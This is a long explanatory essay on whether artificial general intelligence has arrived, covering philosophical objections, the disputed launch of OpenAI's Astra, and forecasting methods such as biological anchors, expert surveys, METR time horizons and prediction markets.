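The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that passing a typed test doesn't prove intelligence, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A computer could pass any such test by looking up replies in a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a human gives the same replies, we also know that a human brain produced them, and Maudlin thinks this is proper evidence, not a bias.

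A table storing a reply for every possible conversation could never exist. With Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, there are 262,000^1,000, or about 10^5,418, possible conversations of 1,000 tokens. Maudlin accepts that the table would be bigger than the visible universe, but says his point is about what intelligence means. The thought experiment does show that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to real models. Kimi K3 fits into 5.6 terabytes, so it can't have stored a reply for every conversation and must calculate its answers from something more compact. This doesn't settle whether that calculation deserves to be called intelligence.

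In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept every test score in the *Nature* argument and still reject its conclusion.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. Vannacci reasons that engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens, so intelligence isn't needed to explain their behaviour. On this account, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

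But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four scholars, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's test also has the odd consequence that there would be no need to call people intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of spikes and synapses.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short reply in *Nature*, offer experimental evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. People and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment. Models usually gave confident answers, even when told the evidence was uncertain. This is a serious weakness in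 a system that people might rely on for advice. But the researchers found it by observing behaviour, so it supports using harder tests more than abandoning behavioural evidence.

### Bodies, goals and learning

Chen and colleagues also reply to critics who think intelligence requires a body. They write that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

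Hawking is a poor example because he was diagnosed at 21, after two decades of ordinary experience with a body. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without movement. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, argues that if AGI means doing almost everything a human mind can do, controlling a hand is one of those things. It seems arbitrary to call this requirement a human-centred bias after choosing a human-centred definition. The designers of the main test batteries also disagree about whether to include bodily control.

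A similar dispute concerns whether general intelligence requires forming one's own goals. Chen and colleagues compare models with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions but never had to initiate anything. Will Conner replies on the same site that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues assume the opposite without arguing for it. OpenAI's definition is partly consistent with Conner's view because it requires high autonomy. However, a person can be brilliant and passive, so autonomy seems more like a requirement for certain jobs than a part of intelligence.

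Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no knowledge of the physical world by arguing that a system has a model of the world if it can say what would happen if things were different. For example, a system would pass this test if it could predict what happens when someone tilts a full cup. The test is reasonable, but current models don't always pass it, as Astra's mistakes about the bookshelf and the flag showed.

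One argument about learning uses the example of two chess masters who are equally good, although one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one year. The analogy works for a skill already learned, but general intelligence also includes learning the next skill, and there the faster learner has a real advantage. Models have improved a lot at learning new skills since February. Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than the median successful player, so the objection that models learn inefficiently now applies mainly to the huge amount of data they need in training and to how little they retain from one task to the next.

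A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks machines should have to match people using the same energy and space. Matching people without those limits, the commenter writes, is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon along a bird's path and claiming to have achieved flight. People may not have as clear an energy advantage as this suggests, at least over a trained model giving short answers.

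### Has the definition changed?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue in their reply that "AGI" originally meant flexible, reliable ability in unfamiliar situations, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and that Chen and colleagues weakened it to mean doing well on benchmarks. Capraro adds, in a summary quoted in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), that doing well on a benchmark is different from handling novelty.

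This is fair criticism of the expert tier, where olympiads and exams resemble the material in a model's training data. But the older meaning already included novelty, and some of the evidence on it has changed. In February, the three critics could describe AI's successes in mathematics as mostly quick recombination of existing methods on fairly obscure problems. That description is harder to apply to the Unique Games Conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis. Their complaints about reliability are still better supported, since the length of time Astra can work alone drops sharply when the required success rate is above 50%.

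Two other responses ask whether the original question has a useful answer. *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, from July 2026, objects both to treating broad competence as a sign of agency or experience and to dismissing it on the grounds that a model only predicts tokens. It recommends asking which tasks a model can perform reliably. This is more practical, but it leaves out why people care about generality. Nobody can test every task in advance, so an employer or a regulator needs some idea of how a system will handle untested tasks.

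### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, who ended his briefing to reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," told them he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". He also said it makes little difference whether a model stores memories in its parameters or in a file, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks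 and colleagues would count the file as a workaround. Astra does not fully meet Brockman's standard either. Huxiu points out that it discarded the shorthand it invented for each ARC game and could not build on it in later tasks.

Under an earlier agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, a declaration of AGI would have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, but the companies have since replaced that trigger with a fixed term. Siegler reports that Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to 吴, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI shortly before the launch as an extremely vague term and came close to calling it irrelevant marketing.

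Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and expects to sell many more chips (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). That gives Huang a reason to make the claim but doesn't make it false. A bigger problem is that he had already said in March, more than five months before Astra came out, that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, 2026). If he was right then, AGI arrived before Astra's release.

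Gary Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the Hendrycks definition, but in his answer he referred to a list of ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester has a point, because the list includes writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries, which almost no human could do. Other tasks are closer to ordinary skill, such as learning a new video game within hours.

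AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, examined both announcements a week after the launch. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web took Brockman to mean systems generally smarter than humans. The society then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't account for, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do jobs that people are paid to do. Astra's scores covered several of the proposed dimensions, but nobody had tested it directly on others. The society's main conclusion was that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. Without one, neither Huang's claim nor any confident claim that Astra had failed was supported.

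Researchers who used the term long before the companies did were just as divided. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

Ben Goertzel has tried Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a strange argument against human-level intelligence, which is usually defined as matching what a capable person can do. Goertzel also calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and expects machines to pass it. His complaint about creativity is more serious, but it would need a test that separates originality from skill.

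Joscha Bach's standard is the strictest and would exclude every current model and every human. He expects a truly intelligent system to be much more compact than a person and to have read far less, while learning and reasoning much better. A model such as Kimi K3 may already be more compact than a brain, but frontier models have read far more than any person.

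## Forecasts of human-level AI

To estimate when human-level AI will arrive, forecasters compare computers with the brain, survey experts, extend trends or look at how people bet. Their dates range from 2027 to 2116. Part of this range comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different milestones.

### When would computers match the brain?

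In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's processing speed at about 10¹³ calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. Both reached it earlier. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002, and by 2017 Nvidia was selling a graphics card that did so for about $700.

Ray Kurzweil overestimated how quickly computing would become cheaper. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. A $700 graphics card released that year managed about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic, a few hundred times less than he expected. He allowed extra time for the software and predicted that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029.

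The time between hardware parity and human-level AI is the hard part to estimate. The Earth Simulator had all the computing power that Moravec thought a brain needed, but scientists used it to model the climate because nobody knew how to make it think. A date for hardware parity marks when a shortage of computing power should stop being the main obstacle, but it doesn't show how long the remaining obstacles will last.

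### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to include the cost of producing the software in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method has three steps:

1. **Running the model.** Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and allowed for engineers' designs being about ten times less efficient, which gives 10¹⁶.
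2. **Training it.** She compared training with several biological processes, or anchors. A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years of life. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Between these extremes she used what researchers knew about training neural networks.
3. **Paying for it.** She estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much a company would spend.

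For the neural network anchors, the amount of training depends on how long the model has to work before it finds out whether it did well:

training FLOP = model's FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples

Training on about 10¹⁴ examples takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ FLOP if the model gets feedback every second, and 10³³ FLOP if each example takes 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes).

A dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the second model would have cost $10¹⁶, far more than the world's annual output. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She had spending on the largest training run reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit. If *t* is the number of years after 2020, the model becomes affordable when

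10¹⁶ ÷ 2^(t/2.5) ÷ 2^(t/2.5) = 10⁹ × 2^((t − 5)/2)

This gives *t* ≈ 20, or 2040. The model with feedback every second becomes affordable in 2032. Cotra put some weight on each anchor, including those that need far more computation, and got a median of about 2050.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be much too slow. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language modelling had been halving about every eight months. Replacing two and a half years with eight months in the equation moves the answer from 2040 to late 2030. In early 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander also named algorithmic progress as the main reason Cotra's date was too late. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, partly because she now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

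Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more basic objection in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's computation can't be used to predict when engineers will discover how to build human-level AI. GPT-4 supports his argument, since its training used more computation than the lifetime anchor without producing anything like an adult's abilities. But Cotra was right that using more computation with fairly simple methods would keep producing more capable systems, which many researchers doubted in 2020. Her method is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for predicting a year.

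### What researchers say

Other forecasts come from surveys of people who know the field, which don't require these calculations. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) that the median answer for a 50% chance was 2040. The mean was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years, because a few respondents chose very distant years, and the survey allowed any year up to 5000.

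*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

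Other respondents were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. The two forecasts are inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. One possible reason for the difference is that respondents who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Imagining the automation of a surgeon's job, for example, may make someone less ready to give an early date for all jobs.

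The newest expert survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel's AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) considered a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
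- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

These dates are conditional, so an expert with these median answers thinks there is only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance that the system will exist by 2050. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057. The main text of the institute's post compares the system with professionals at the 90th percentile, but a footnote compares it with the best human performance.

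The table shows how much the answers depend on the question and on who answers it:

| Survey | What has to happen | Median or combined 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
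| AI 2025 forecasting survey | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 2030 figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It is the earliest date in the table even though the survey's definition is demanding, most likely because of who responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* broadly describes the respondents as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety and to fill in a survey about AI progress.

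Small changes in wording can matter even more than the definition. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same institute, in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of unlikely events for comparison. Few people have a settled belief about such questions, and probably few have one about when AGI will arrive.

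### Extending the trend in task lengths

The most influential trend comes from the evaluation organisation METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed expressing an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them METR takes an average of the successful times. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve, which one can write as

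P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here P is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when *t* = *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work by itself, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. If Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, are horizons of this kind, β is about 0.6. The same curve would put Astra's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on details such as a few broken tasks, so this figure only illustrates how much the required reliability matters.

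From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Starting from there, the two rates give quite different dates:

| Human time needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
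|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | spring 2028 | spring 2027 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) because Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. But METR had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

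Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. A test with a hundred sums is a hundred short tasks, and she suspects that most software projects lasting months are also bundles of shorter ones. If so, agents that can each complete an 80-hour task might together be able to complete a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could take two months, and people benefit from understanding the whole project.

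Statisticians have also questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. For AI, tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

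Other errors affect forecasts less than they seem to. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. If METR's times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. On the faster trend, that would shift a forecast by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

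A bigger problem is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. They are self-contained and have answers a program can check, and people attempt them with no background knowledge, as a new employee would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months on the faster trend. A growing gap would make the forecasts less accurate still, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

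METR has started to test this itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results fit the pattern in mathematics and office work, where models do best when a program can check the answer. Even if a trend in checkable tasks continues for years, it may not help predict when a model will be able to choose a good research question.

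### Is progress itself speeding up?

Extrapolation also fails if the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability by April, driven by models that reason before answering. Since then, the question has been whether AI is speeding up its own development.

From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared two periods:

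- Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Counting models from all developers, the figure is only 1.4.

Overall, METR judged the current acceleration to be "around twice", though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in computing power did not cause it. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change soon.

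Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. It is also unclear what "twice as fast" means. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, a scale whose units always represent the same amount of change. If a point on the index stands for a smaller gain now than it did in 2024, the steeper line could be partly an effect of the scale. If a point stands for a larger gain, the line could understate the acceleration.

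The estimate strongly influenced the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. Its members have repeatedly changed their forecasts. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to replace a leading company's software engineers in late 2029. By April he had changed this to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

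They reason that AI alone is now making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends, including the quality of AI's research judgment, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and how much more work employees say they get done with it. Most of the resulting dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

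This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the trends start from METR's figure or from data that Anthropic supplied, so a mistake in either would affect many of the forecasts. If the true acceleration is 1.3, which METR considers plausible, AI's contribution would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24 and the August forecasts would need much less revision. A superhuman AI researcher is also a narrower target than AGI. It wouldn't have to count eggs, plan a wedding or fold a shirt, though Lifland and colleagues expect it to help build systems that could.

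### Bets and personal predictions

Forecasting websites and markets combine the predictions of people who stand to lose money or, on Metaculus, reputation if they are wrong. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. To qualify, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

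The Metaculus question is hard to compare with the surveys because it includes a model car task, while most recent versions of the surveys leave out physical work or would allow it to come last. Language models had passed the question's required exam scores by 2025, so the date now depends largely on robots. Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived in software could still predict 2033 on Metaculus without contradicting themselves.

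Financial markets offer an indirect forecast. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, they would see less reason to save, and real interest rates would rise. A standard formula is

r = ρ + θg

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having money now, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *g* is the growth in consumption. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Real rates in 2023 were nowhere near that. But most investors may simply not have considered the possibility, and rates could also stay low if they expected the gains to go to a few companies.

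Individuals' forecasts are even harder to interpret. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists forecasts of 2026–2027 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; 2028–2030 from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; 2029 from Elon Musk; and 2040 to 2050 or later from Yann LeCun. These dates came from interviews and posts in which each speaker may have meant something different. LeCun doesn't think general intelligence exists, so his date must be for something else, presumably human-level ability. Amodei, Musk and LeCun also run AI companies, so they have an interest in which approach investors believe in.

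Demis Hassabis called the AI systems of January 2026 "nowhere near" AGI, yet he gave about a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of the decade. The two statements are compatible if he expects a few important discoveries in the next four years. His standard for AGI covers all human cognitive abilities, including scientific invention. François Chollet said in 2025 that he had shortened his estimate from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen before. Astra's success at his foundation's games is further evidence of this ability to adapt.

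### Scoring a forecast when nobody agrees on the target

A forecast of a clear event is easy to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. In 2025 a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. AI systems helped to settle two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, in autumn 2026:

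- Someone who said 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04.
- Someone who said 50% scores 0.25.
- Someone who said 30% scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49.

The panel also underestimated the pace of AI progress in other cases. In spring 2026 its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an earlier finding by the institute that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks. These cases are a reason to suspect that the panel's forecast of 2050 is too late.

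The AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress that year was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. If METR is right, AI's effect on research has since moved five months ahead of the scenario.

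Predicting benchmark results accurately doesn't necessarily mean predicting AGI accurately. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey were about right on that year's benchmarks, and they expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. Someone who expected this in 2060 could have made the same benchmark predictions, because the benchmarks don't measure most of the abilities that would determine which date is right, such as lasting memory or judgment in messy work.

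Forecasters have tried two ways of deciding whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus fixed its conditions in advance, so its question can be scored, but the result depends on a task involving a model car. Members of the expert panel instead predict whether most of them will agree that AGI exists. This allows for common sense, but they have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as technology. A contract that paid out when a leading company announced AGI would be worse than either, because both buyers and sellers would have had grounds to claim the money after OpenAI's ambiguous launch of Astra.
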